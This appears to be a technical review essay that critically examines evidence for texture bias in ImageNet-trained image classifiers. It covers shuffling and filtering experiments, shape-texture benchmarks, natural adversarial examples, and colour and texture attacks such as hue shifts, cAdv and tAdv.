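Twenty people did the same task. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and clicked on a category name or "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if its probabilities for all the ImageNet classes in the right category added up to more than 0.5.

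| Relative accuracy | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% |

By this measure, a ResNet-50 with basic training relies about as much on texture as on global shape, and much more on local shape than on either. The 0.5 threshold makes the network look somewhat more fragile than it is. If its most probable category counts as the answer, ResNet-50 keeps 36% without local shape and 84% with reduced texture, but the order of the cues stays the same. People also lose most when local shape is disrupted, but far less than the network does. The gap is 49 percentage points for local shape and 18 for texture.

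Modern training, with more varied image augmentation and a longer schedule, more than doubles the share of its accuracy that ResNet-50 keeps without local shape. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had elaborate training and still kept less than a quarter of their accuracy, so training is not the only factor. The vision transformers in the study did about as well as the better CNNs or somewhat better.

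In a 224-pixel image, the squares of the 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide and those of the 6 × 6 grid about 37. Fur or bark with a pattern finer than 37 pixels survives both shuffles, as do many small parts such as eyes and beaks, so a network that decided by texture alone would lose little accuracy in either case. ResNet-50's accuracy drops sharply between the two sizes, which suggests that it depends on contours that span more than 37 pixels but mostly fit within 75. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets had shown that 33-pixel patches contain enough evidence to classify most of ImageNet, but an ordinary ResNet-50 apparently does not rely on such patches alone, or it would withstand the shuffling better.

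The most important cue also depends on the training data. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on aerial and satellite photographs, where classes such as fields and residential areas consist largely of repeated patterns. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, these networks lost much more accuracy under the texture filter and less under shuffling.

The choice of photographs probably makes reliance on texture look smaller than it is. Burgert and colleagues selected mostly images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and these likely contain several good clues, so losing one does little harm. Sixteen broad categories are also easier to tell apart than 1,000 narrow ones. When they repeated the analysis on all 1,000 classes, relative accuracy averaged 62% under the texture filter and 24% under the 6 × 6 shuffle. Local shape still mattered more than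 texture for 88% of the classes, but the average loss of 38% under the texture filter is not negligible. The classes with unusually high reliance on texture included the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the American alligator and the bath towel. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among those with unusually low reliance on local shape.

Shuffling creates false edges where the squares meet, which could exaggerate the importance of shape. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied thin lines from these borders onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the relative accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 to 54%, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. With a 4 × 4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. Moving the squares did additional damage at both sizes, but with the 8 × 8 grid about half of the total loss occurred with the lines alone. ConvNeXtV2 kept a relative accuracy of 91%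 with the 8 × 8 lines, so part of its advantage over the basic ResNet-50 could come from tolerance for stray lines rather than better use of shape.

### Does the filter remove the texture?

The 80% figure is only as good as the filter behind it. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of the pixels q around it, using weights proportional to

exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σ_s²) · exp(−(I_p − I_q)² / 2σ_c²),

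where I is the pixel's colour value. The first factor favours pixels that are close by, and the second favours pixels of similar colour. A neighbour whose colour differs by σ_c gets 61% of the weight of an identical one, and a neighbour that differs by 3σ_c gets about 1%. Faint grain therefore averages out, while a sharp boundary between an object and its background largely survives. But the stripes of a zebra are sharp boundaries too. The filter removes least from high-contrast textures, which may well be the ones most useful for classification.

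Burgert and colleagues checked the bilateral filter with two measures of fine detail, the contrast within small windows and the share of the image's energy in high frequencies. On average, 52% of the original value remained. Only 18% remained on the shape measures after the 6 × 6 shuffle, so the experiment compares a mild treatment with a strong one. Part of the remaining 52% must come from outlines, because any sharp edge raises both measures of fine detail, but nobody knows how much. Stronger smoothing doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes shape. A Gaussian blur left only 35% of the fine detail, but it reduced the shape measures to 66%, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments reduce features without eliminating them.

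A rough correction shows how much this could matter. If accuracy fell in proportion to the information removed, the basic ResNet-50 would lose about 43% of its accuracy on the 16 categories when all texture was removed, and about 88% when all local shape was removed. On all 1,000 classes, it would lose about 79% and 92%. Losses may not be proportional, so these numbers should not be taken literally. They do suggest that ranking local shape above texture is fairly safe, but that texture may matter more than it seemed to.

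Kim and colleagues similarly argue that the suppression method does not fully account for low-level texture cues. They also compared ResNet-50s trained in different ways and found that the method showed no shift toward shape in networks whose training was meant to promote it. This second criticism is weaker because it assumes that such training succeeds. Training on repainted photographs might teach a network to ignore the paint without making it rely more on contours, in which case the method would be correct to show no shift. The comparison also included only three networks with explicit shape training.

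### Shapes and textures presented alone

Kim and colleagues propose a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, that puts shape and texture in separate images. It contains 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories, such as the hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as the strawberry and the cheetah, have a distinctive texture. For shape, they isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, they cut patches from within the object's outline and rearranged them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, a much smaller gap than on cue-conflict images, where the figures were 78% and 42%.

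The benchmark gives each network two separate scores. If r_i is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all classes for image i, the sensitivity to a cue is

(1/N) · Σ_i 1/r_i,

taken over the N images that show that cue. A network that ranks the correct class first, second and fourth on three images scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. Unlike accuracy, this gives partial credit for near misses. The table compares the sensitivities of six CNNs with the shape-bias scores that Kim and colleagues measured on the original cue-conflict images.

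| | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Inception v3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

ResNet-50 is equally sensitive to shape and texture, although it chooses the texture class for almost four out of five of the cue-conflict images where it chooses either the shape or the texture class. Among the CNNs, shape sensitivity rose with the size of the image region that a network's late filters can respond to (the correlation was 0.94), and texture sensitivity fell. As expected, BagNets, which process only small patches of the image, have the lowest shape sensitivity.

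ResNet-50's equal scores don't prove that it has no bias, because they depend on which categories the researchers chose. They chose categories that people and networks recognize easily from a single cue, and ten harder shapes would have lowered the shape score. When Kim and colleagues included less distinctive categories, their benchmark no longer showed the expected effects of shape training. The benchmark also doesn't measure reliance, because a network that can recognize a cheetah from its spots alone might do just as well from its outline if the spots were missing.

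### Texture in ordinary photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, share the view that cue-conflict images contain an unnatural amount of texture, but they reached a very different conclusion from Burgert and colleagues. They argue that texture largely determines whether a network classifies a real photograph correctly. Their method begins with 362,880 synthetic images of 56 kinds of texture, such as striped, fluffy or grid-like. They gave these to ResNet-50 and seven other CNNs and counted how often each texture led to each ImageNet class. From the counts they computed a Texture Association Value for every texture i and class j,

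TAV_ij = P(j | i) · (1 − H_i) · P(i | j) · (1 − H_j).

P(j | i) is the share of images with texture i that the network assigns to class j, and P(i | j) is the share of texture images assigned to class j that have texture i. H_i and H_j are the entropies of these two distributions. Each is zero when all the images fall into one group and grows as they spread out. Suppose a network classifies 90% of grids as window screens and the rest as one other class, so H_i is 0.33. Of the images it classifies as window screens, 80% are grids and the rest have one other texture, so H_j is 0.50. The association between grids and window screens is then 0.9 · (1 − 0.33) · 0.8 · (1 − 0.50), or about 0.24. The value is high only when the network assigns most images with the texture to that class and most of the texture images it assigns to the class have that texture.

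Many of the strongest associations make sense, such as grids with window screens and waffled surfaces with waffle irons. ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of the texture images with close to 100% confidence. A texture alone can therefore be enough for a confident answer, which is consistent with the high texture sensitivities on REFINED-BIAS.

To identify the texture in each real photograph, Hoak and colleagues compared the network's probabilities for all 1,000 classes with each texture's association values and chose the texture with the most similar profile. They called the texture assigned most often within a class its dominant texture. On the ImageNet validation set, accuracy differed by up to 66% and confidence by up to 40% between photographs with their class's dominant texture and photographs with another texture.

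This procedure infers the texture from the network's prediction, without a separate measurement of the picture. Suppose a network puts all its probability on class j. The similarity to texture i is then TAV_ij / ‖TAV_i‖, where ‖TAV_i‖ is the norm of the vector of values for that texture. This expression depends on the photograph only through the predicted class, so every photograph that the network confidently assigns to class j gets the same texture. Correctly classified photographs of waffle irons would all share one texture, while misclassified ones would get the texture associated with the wrong class. A large gap in accuracy would follow even if the network had used no texture at all. Real predictions spread some probability over other classes, which weakens the effect, but confident predictions come close to this case.

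Hoak and colleagues checked the assigned textures against human judgment. Ten graduate students chose the best of four texture names for each photograph and agreed with the method 61% of the time, where random guessing would give about 25%. Agreement exceeded 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but was only 13% for "cobwebbed". The labels are therefore not arbitrary, but one would also expect agreement if the network recognized most objects by other means, since a photograph correctly classified as a honeycomb usually contains a honeycomb pattern. To show that texture caused the network's classifications, the researchers would need to identify the texture independently of the network or change it while leaving the rest of the photograph alone.

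### Natural adversarial examples

The same study also makes a claim about ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that networks tend to misclassify with high confidence. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced the set, describes filtering out photographs that are easy to classify, including those a network can classify using spurious cues. The remaining photographs are unaltered, so they are not semantic adversarial examples in the usual sense. Still, if texture bias explained why networks misclassify them, it would be a more plausible explanation for why deliberate attacks work.

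Hoak and colleagues report that more than 90% of these photographs contain a texture other than the dominant one of their true class. In up to 60%, the texture matches the dominant one of the predicted class and not that of the true class. They conclude that natural adversarial examples are a consequence of texture bias. Their argument began when they noticed very similar patterns in photographs of unrelated objects that ResNet-50 had misclassified as honeycombs. These examples are suggestive, but the problem with the texture labels also affects the statistics. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A was 0.00%, so every predicted class was wrong, and the assigned texture follows the predicted class. With 56 textures and 1,000 classes, about 18 classes share each dominant texture. If a network chose its wrong answers at random, about 98% of them would belong to classes with a different texture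 from the true one, so a figure above 90% is roughly what any kind of error would produce.

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suggest a rival explanation, that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds make many of these photographs difficult. They tested this with object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, built on the same networks as the classifiers. The detectors were much more accurate than the corresponding classifiers, and the one based on EfficientNet-B7 reached 53.95%. This makes a mismatch between the object's own surface and its class a less likely explanation for many of the errors. Texture could still play a part, because a background can mislead a network through its texture, and a detector avoids that by concentrating on the object.

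A more direct test is whether networks with less texture bias do better on ImageNet-A. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. Since the architecture was the same throughout, it could not account for any differences. Eight of the networks show the pattern:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape-bias score | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
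|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 | 76.2% | 0.0% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 2.4% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 3.9% |
| NoisyMix | 0.32 | 77.1% | 3.3% |
| AugMix | 0.30 | 77.5% | 3.7% |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 0.23 | 77.4% | 4.1% |
| timm recipe A3 | 0.13 | 77.6% | 6.4% |
| Torchvision recipe V2 | 0.17 | 80.3% | 16.7% |

Only networks with a strong texture bias improved substantially on ImageNet-A, which is the opposite of what Hoak and colleagues' explanation predicts. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the misleading cues in these photographs may have more to do with shape, and that a network needs some texture bias to overcome them. The original network's score of zero isn't useful evidence, because the filtering removed the kind of photographs that such networks classify correctly.

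The two strongest training recipes in the study also raise accuracy on ordinary photographs, so part of the pattern may be that better networks do better everywhere. The four networks in the table with ImageNet accuracies between 77% and 78% allow a fairer comparison, and their ImageNet-A accuracy also falls as shape bias rises. But four networks are very few, and a low shape-bias score doesn't guarantee high ImageNet-A accuracy. Shape-ResNet, whose training included stylized images, scored 0.23 in Kim and colleagues' measurements and reached only 2.2% on ImageNet-A. These results count heavily against texture bias being the main reason these photographs fool networks, though they don't establish that texture bias helps.

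### Whether the explanation needs preference or reliance

The toy model shows how a network can prefer texture without relying on it. Its margin is M = w·T + (1 − w)·S, where w is the weight on texture. If w is 0.6 and both cues support the correct class with strength 1 (T = S = 1), removing the texture sets T to 0 and leaves M = 0.4, so the answer stays correct. Replacing the texture with an equally strong one from another class sets T to −1 and makes M = −0.2, so the answer is wrong. This network would follow texture in every balanced conflict, yet its relative accuracy without texture would be 100%. Real photographs vary in how strongly each cue supports the correct class, so a real network would lose some accuracy when texture is removed. Still, ResNet-50's shape-bias score of 0.22 is consistent with its keeping 80% of its accuracy under the texture filter.

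The evidence therefore supports the explanation's first claim, that networks decide largely by texture, only as a claim about preference. When the pattern of one class covers an object of another, most ImageNet-trained CNNs follow the pattern more often than the shape, although the original images exaggerate this by filling the background and mixing in colours and contours. But ResNet-50, the best-studied network, relies more on local shape than on texture for most classes. Texture may still matter more for particular classes and for networks that see only small patches.

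A preference for texture over shape is enough to explain an attack that paints another class's pattern over an object, because the attack creates a conflict between the two cues. An attack that only weakens or recolours the surface introduces no competing texture, so texture bias explains it only if the network relies on texture. Even for the first kind of attack, the shape-bias score doesn't measure how much foreign texture it takes to change a network's answer, since cue-conflict images contain a great deal of it. Painting a new pattern over an object can also break up its local contours. The suppression experiments found a larger gap between people and ResNet-50 when local contours were suppressed than when texture was, so a texture attack could succeed because it damages the contours.

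## How do colour and texture attacks fool a classifier?

Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack shifts every pixel in an image by the same two numbers. *Natural Color Fool*, a 2022 paper on colour attacks, credits it as the first semantic attack of this kind. Bhattad and colleagues followed with two attacks that can change each part of an image differently. cAdv recolours regions of a photograph, and tAdv adds texture statistics from another image. All three attacks are very effective when aimed directly at an ordinary network, but none of them replaces an object's texture as plainly as a cue-conflict image does.

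### One colour shift for the whole image

Hosseini and Poovendran first convert an image from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is a position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1, with red at both ends. Saturation runs from grey at 0 to the most vivid colour at 1. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue components. The attack adds a shift δH to every hue and a shift δS to every saturation:

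new hue = (hue + δH) mod 1

new saturation = saturation + δS, clipped to the range 0 to 1

new value = old value

With δH = 0.2 and δS = 0.3, a pinkish red with hue 0.95 and saturation 0.5 wraps around the colour wheel to hue 0.15, a yellow, and its saturation rises to 0.8. The attack shifts every pixel by the same amount, which keeps the picture smooth. Changing each pixel independently would give the attacker far more options but would cover the image with visible noise.

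The attacker finds the two numbers by trial and error, using only the network's predictions, not its weights. On each of up to 1,000 trials, the attacker draws δH from the whole colour wheel and δS from a range that starts at zero and widens slowly, reaching about ±0.2 by the 200th trial. The search stops as soon as the prediction changes. Because large saturation shifts become possible only late in the search, the altered image tends to stay about as colourful as the original.

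The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The last column of the table gives accuracy under attack as a share of accuracy on clean images.

| Network | Clean images | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 6% |
| Network with adversarial training | 87.3% | 8.4% | 10% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images too | 89.9% | 69.1% | 77% |

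The attack succeeds largely because it tries many changes of hue. A single random change fooled VGG16 on a little over 14% of the images, but 1,000 trials fooled it on about 94% of those it had classified correctly. Its robustness to hue is therefore fairly good on average but very poor in the worst case. Some images are also much harder to attack than others. If every trial had a 14% chance of success on every image, 30 trials would fool the network on 99% of them, yet all 1,000 trials failed on about 6%.

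A tint can also make the network assign an image to a particular wrong class. When Hosseini and Poovendran chose the class in advance, the search succeeded 35.4% of the time. On average, different tints could therefore make the network mistake an image for about three of the nine wrong classes.

Adversarial training against small pixel changes hardly helped, while training on randomly shifted copies helped far more. Random copies are usually poor preparation for an attacker who searches for the worst case, but this attack varies only two numbers, so the copies cover most of what the search could find. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that the retrained network has not necessarily learned higher-level features and is probably still vulnerable to other semantic attacks.

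The retraining varied colour but left the local patterns of fur, feathers and paintwork largely unchanged, so it would have done little to reduce the network's reliance on texture. Yet it removed most of the vulnerability. The original network's errors therefore seem to have come from what it had learned about colour, regardless of how much it relied on texture or shape.

### A shape bias that should have protected the network

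Hosseini and Poovendran changed colour because people recognise objects by shape, but they believed that ImageNet-trained networks do too. If the networks they attacked had shared this bias and relied on it to classify images, the attack should mostly have failed.

For the claim about networks, they cited *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which adapted the word-learning experiments with children. Each trial used three pictures, for example a silver tuning fork as the new object, a black tuning fork that matched its shape and a silver guitar capo that matched its colour. The researchers compared the responses to each picture in Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet, just before its final classification step. They gave the new object the label of the picture with the more similar responses. This was the shape match 68% of the time for photographs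 of objects from a psychology laboratory and 97% of the time for pictures from the internet.

Ritter and colleagues tested shape against colour, not texture, so their result is compatible with the later finding that CNNs prefer texture to shape. A network can prefer texture to shape and still prefer shape to colour.

A bias towards shape is also compatible with the success of the colour attack. The test for that bias compared similarities among three objects. It did not measure ImageNet classification, let alone classification after a search for the most damaging colour. Even if a network usually relies more on shape, colour can still change its classification when the attacker may choose any colour. The two studies also examined different networks. Ritter and colleagues found that the size of the bias varied considerably even among 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random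 starting weights and had nearly identical accuracy, so a score from one ImageNet network is a poor guide to the bias of a VGG16 trained on small images of ten classes.

### The same attack on ImageNet

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, which leaves little room for fine texture. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) applied the hue attack to ImageNet and replaced random search with gradient-based search. At each step, the attack computed how a small change in hue would affect the network's loss, then shifted the hue by a fixed amount in the direction that increased the loss. It could use any hue on the colour wheel but could not change the saturation.

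On ImageNet, this attack lowered the accuracy of a standard network from 76.1% to 50.9%, so it kept 67% of its correct answers. An adversarially trained network fell from 62.4% to 38.1% and kept 61%. These losses are serious, though much smaller than on CIFAR-10. Larger photographs probably offer more evidence besides colour, and ImageNet's variety may already teach a network that cars come in many colours. The search was also weaker. It took ten steps from a random starting hue and could get stuck at a tint that is only locally the worst, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower. The texture bias explanation is about ImageNet-trained networks, so the ImageNet figures are the relevant ones, and they suggest that most correct answers do not depend on the right overall hue.

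A hue shift does not isolate colour perfectly, because it can also change perceived brightness. Hosseini and Poovendran describe value as the channel that holds the object's structure, but value is not the same as perceived brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have the maximum value, yet a standard greyscale conversion makes yellow 226 and blue 29 on a scale from 0 to 255. A shift of half the colour wheel swaps the two colours, so a yellow bird against a blue sky goes from light on dark to dark on light. Natural colours are less vivid, so the effect is usually milder, but a hue shift can still weaken, strengthen or reverse the contrast at an object's edges. They also note that CNNs do badly on negatives, which swap light and dark, and that people find negatives harder than colour-shifted images. Some of the errors might therefore come from altered contrast rather than from colour itself.

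### How cAdv chooses colours

Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack avoids this problem by keeping the lightness of every pixel. It separates a photograph into a lightness channel L, which is close to a black-and-white print, and two colour channels, which it discards. A colorization network, trained to colour black-and-white photographs plausibly, then produces new colours. Besides L, the network takes a set of colour hints h and a mask m that marks where the hints apply. A user might place one red dot on a car, and the network would spread the red over the bodywork and stop at the edges.

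 In cAdv, an optimization takes the place of the user. It adjusts the hints and the mask step by step to minimise

J(F(C(L, h, m)), t),

where C is the colorization network, F the classifier under attack and t the wrong class that the attacker has chosen. J is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to t. It is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%. The calculation runs backward through both networks, so the attacker has to know the classifier's weights.

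Colours that fool a classifier may still look absurd to people. To avoid this, Bhattad and colleagues grouped the pixels of each photograph into eight clusters by colour and measured the colorization network's uncertainty about each cluster. Uncertainty is fairly low for a road, which is usually grey, and high for an umbrella, which could be almost any colour. In their preferred setting, the attack starts with 50 hints taken from the original colours of the four clusters with the lowest uncertainty. These hints help keep the road's original colour while leaving the umbrella's free to change. A later attack, ColorFool, handled realism differently. According to *Natural Color Fool*, its users have to single out the things whose colours people are sensitive to, which are sky, water, plants and other people, and it recolours everything else without such control.

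In white-box attacks on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, cAdv made the classifier predict the attacker's chosen class almost every time. Its success rate was far higher than the 35.4% a uniform tint achieved on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker had to hit one class out of 1,000 rather than one out of ten. Much of this gain arises because cAdv can colour regions differently and uses the model's weights.

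### Typical colours and coloured blobs

Bhattad and colleagues also tried a cruder version, which changes the weights of the colorization network and gives it no hints. This version turned the grey road blue. It added blue when the target was a tench and green when it was a golf cart, colours that are common in photographs of those classes. Bhattad and colleagues take this as a sign that classifiers associate certain colours with certain classes.

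That is a reasonable reading, but it concerns colour, not texture. In both examples, the colour also probably comes from the background, such as the green grass around golf carts. The evidence consists of examples that people judged by eye. A firmer test would give photographs the average colours of a class, without any optimization, and count how often the classifier's predictions shifted toward that class.

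Texture also matters in cAdv, because its images contain isoluminant blobs, patches that differ from their surroundings in colour but not in lightness. The attack doesn't change the lightness channel, so every pattern it adds must be of this kind and would vanish in a black-and-white print. People see fine detail much less well in colour than in lightness, so they may hardly notice the blobs. A CNN, however, receives the red, green and blue values at full resolution, and its filters can respond to a boundary between two colours as readily as to one between light and dark.

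A scattering of blobs could affect the classifier as a new surface pattern, as a set of false contours, or simply as a quantity of the right colour. The attack's success rate can't distinguish these explanations. Blurring only the colour channels of a successful cAdv image could help separate them, because it would remove the blobs but keep the broad colours of each region. If the classifier still gave the target class, colour alone would be enough. If it returned to the correct class, the pattern must have mattered. Without such a test, cAdv shows that these networks are very sensitive to colour in the worst case, but not how much of that sensitivity is due to texture.

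### How tAdv adds a texture

The texture attack looks like a more direct test, because it uses the same kind of statistics as style transfer. The attacker picks a target class, finds a photograph of that class to serve as the texture source, and then changes the pixels of the victim image x to minimise

α · L_texture(x, s) + β · J(F(x), t),

where s is the source. The texture loss compares Gram matrices of the two images, computed with VGG-19. The classification loss J is the same as in cAdv and rewards any change that makes the target class more probable, whether or not it has anything to do with texture.

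The Gram matrices differ slightly from those in the original texture model. An ordinary Gram matrix records which filters of one layer respond at the same places. The version in tAdv pairs filters from two adjacent layers, m and n:

G_ij = Σ_p f_i,p(m) · U f_j,p(n),

where p runs over positions and U enlarges the coarser map of layer n to the size of layer m. Suppose a filter for fine stripes responds with (1, 0, 2, 0) at four positions, and a filter for a larger patch of fur responds with (3, 1) at two. Enlarged, the second map becomes (3, 3, 1, 1), and the entry is 1·3 + 0·3 + 2·1 + 0·1 = 5. The matrix thus records how fine patterns go together with somewhat larger ones. Bhattad and colleagues found that this produced more natural images than matching each layer separately.

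The texture loss adds up the squared differences between the two images' matrices and divides them by the standard deviation of the victim's matrix entries, which limits the change. Unlike style transfer, tAdv has no content loss to preserve the layout, but the layout survives because the optimization starts from the victim photograph and stops after a few steps. If the optimization kept running, it would turn the photograph into something like a painting.

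A random source photograph works but leaves visible traces. The standard version of the attack uses the photograph from the target class whose features are closest to the victim image's, so that the statistics need to change only slightly. With α = 250 and β = 0.001, this version made ResNet-50 predict the target class in about 98% of cases.

### Is the added texture what fools the network?

Later papers repeat the description of tAdv as texture transfer. *Natural Color Fool* describes it as infusing the texture of another image, and Hsiung and colleagues use almost the same words. This is accurate as a description of the procedure, since one of tAdv's two losses pulls the image toward another texture, but it doesn't establish whether that texture causes the classifier's error.

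In a cue-conflict image, elephant skin visibly covers the cat, whereas in a typical tAdv image the object keeps its own fur or paintwork. The change is faint and consists mainly of fine, high-frequency detail, as in an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The classification loss, which is normally used to produce such perturbations, would be enough to fool the network by itself.

The appendix to Bhattad and colleagues' paper contains two comparisons that help to separate the losses:

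| Version of tAdv | Reached the target class |
|---|---|
| Standard version, α = 250 | 98% |
| Texture from a random image | 99.67% |
| No classification loss, α = 250 | 25.00% |
| No classification loss, α of 500 or more | 95.9–99.6% |

The results with a random texture source are the most informative, because the attack reached its target at least as often with an unrelated texture as with one from the target class. If the classifier were relying on the new texture, giving a car the texture statistics of a bark photograph should shift the prediction toward trees, not toward the attacker's chosen target, a tench. In these cases, the classification loss must have moved the prediction to the target.

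Without the classification loss, success at the standard texture weight fell from 98% to 25%, so most of the successes needed that loss. The three figures reported for higher weights may well be a copying error, because they match the three in the row for β = 0.0001 to the second decimal, and separate experiments are very unlikely to give such an exact match. If the figures are correct, the texture loss alone succeeds almost always at those weights, which would strongly support the texture explanation.

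The jump is also odd because, when β is zero, the texture loss is the only term left and α just multiplies it by a constant. Doubling α therefore doesn't change which image has the lowest loss. A larger α can affect the size of the first steps and when the optimizer stops, which may matter with so few steps, but a rise from 25% to nearly 100% would still need explaining. It seems safer not to rely on the three figures.

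The remaining 25% is still meaningful because, with 1,000 classes, a change unrelated to the target would almost never produce the target class. For at least some images, then, matching the texture statistics of a target-class photograph can be enough to produce that class. These cases are easier than random pairings would be, because the standard source is a photograph that already resembles the victim image.

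Even here, it isn't clear that the network responded to texture in the ordinary sense. Gram matrices are calculated from VGG-19's responses, and VGG-19 is itself vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Many tiny pixel changes, each aligned with the filters, can add up to a large change in the responses and so in the Gram matrix. An optimizer can therefore make a cat image's statistics resemble those of elephant skin without adding anything a person would recognize as elephant skin. If ResNet-50 then misclassifies the image, it may be reacting to the same invisible detail rather than to a recognizable repeated pattern.

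The texture loss may mainly affect what the perturbation looks like. Bhattad and colleagues set the weights so that it contributed much more to each step than the classification loss did, which supports their reading. But an ordinary perturbation needs very little pixel change to succeed, so a small contribution that always points toward the target class can determine whether the attack works. On present evidence, tAdv is better described as an adversarial perturbation with texture-like statistics than as replacing one texture with another, and its high success rate provides little evidence about texture bias.

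### What the human participants judged

The explanation also requires that people still see the original object. Hosseini and Poovendran judged for themselves that the objects in their images remained recognizable. Bhattad and colleagues showed online workers an attacked photograph and the original and asked them to choose the one that looked more realistic. The average scores were 0.476 for cAdv and 0.433 for tAdv, where 0.5 would mean that the workers could not tell the two photographs apart.

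Workers picked the untouched photograph over the tAdv version about 57% of the time. They noticed tAdv's faint, fine-grained change slightly more often than the large changes of colour, which suggests that the colorization network produces realistic colours. This comparison also shows why the number of altered pixels, or the size of the alteration, is a poor measure of what people notice.

But nobody asked the workers what the photographs showed. In principle, an image could look realistic but show a different object, or look unrealistic while the object stays clear. In terms of the definition in *SCOOTER*, the study tests whether people notice the modification, not whether their label stays the same. This omission probably matters little for these two attacks, because a cAdv image contains the complete black-and-white photograph, in which people easily recognize objects, and tAdv changes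 too little to hide a car. It matters more for the texture explanation, which is about why people are not fooled. People may resist cAdv because they go by shape, but they would also resist tAdv if they could not see most of what it adds.

### Transfer to an adversarially trained network

If tAdv is close to an ordinary perturbation, a network trained against ordinary perturbations should resist it. Bhattad and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-152 on attack images they had generated using other networks. The tAdv images fooled it only 2.1% to 6.9% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, and the cAdv images 10% to 19%. The paper's abstract describes both kinds of perturbation as effective against an adversarially trained model, but these figures hardly support that claim for tAdv.

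The difference between the attacks fits the account above, because tAdv mostly makes small pixel changes of the kind adversarial training covers, whereas cAdv makes large, smooth changes. But the texture explanation could also explain this result. If adversarial training made a network rely less on texture, the network would also resist a real texture attack.

More basically, these rates are weak evidence because they come from targeted transfer. The attacker adjusted each image until a particular network gave a chosen wrong answer, and another network's boundaries around that class may be quite different. If the target was a tench and the ResNet-152 classifies a recoloured car as a lizard, the recolouring has stopped the network from recognising the car, but the attack still counts as a failure.

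The comparison between the two attacks is also uneven, because cAdv can change colours over a large area, while tAdv stops when its changes are still faint. The larger effect of cAdv could therefore come from its larger changes, not from the classifier being more vulnerable to changes in colour than in texture. Stronger versions of tAdv might transfer better, but they would also look less natural.

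Adversarially trained networks appear much less robust when attacks are computed directly on them. The random colour search reduced such a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.4%. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues' attack changed only the hue and made their adversarially trained network misclassify 39% of the images it had classified correctly. The networks and measures differ, and an untargeted attack is easier, but the comparison shows that a transfer rate of 10% or 19% is weak evidence of robustness to colour changes. For tAdv, the corresponding experiment would compute the texture change on the adversarially trained network itself, with and without the classification loss.

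## Is sensitivity to colour part of texture bias?

Sensitivity to colour is mostly a separate weakness from texture bias. Recolouring an object leaves most of its surface pattern in place, so it would barely affect a network that relied only on that pattern. The two are easy to confuse because the images researchers use to measure and reduce texture bias differ from ordinary photographs in both colour and texture.

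### What a change of hue leaves in place

Suppose a photograph shows a tiger with fur of red, green and blue values (200, 120, 40) and stripes of (30, 30, 30). A standard greyscale conversion gives the fur a brightness of 135 and the stripes 30. Shifting the hue by a third of the colour wheel moves each value to the next channel, so the fur turns green, (40, 200, 120), with a brightness of 143. The stripes have no hue, so they don't change. The tiger is now green but has almost the same pattern of light and dark. An equal shift in the other direction turns the fur purple and lowers its brightness to 82. The stripes then contrast less with the fur, but they are still darker than it and in the same places.

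A hue shift changes the image's colour statistics, meaning which colours it contains and in what amounts. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) treats the shift as a rotation of colour space around the line of greys that runs from black to white. A rotation preserves distances, so neighbouring pixels differ by as much after the shift as before, except where a value would leave the permitted range. Even a pattern that consists only of colour differences, such as red berries among equally bright green leaves, survives in new colours. Converting the image to greyscale would erase that pattern, so a greyscale test can remove some texture and contours along with the colour.

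### Why the evidence mixes colour and texture

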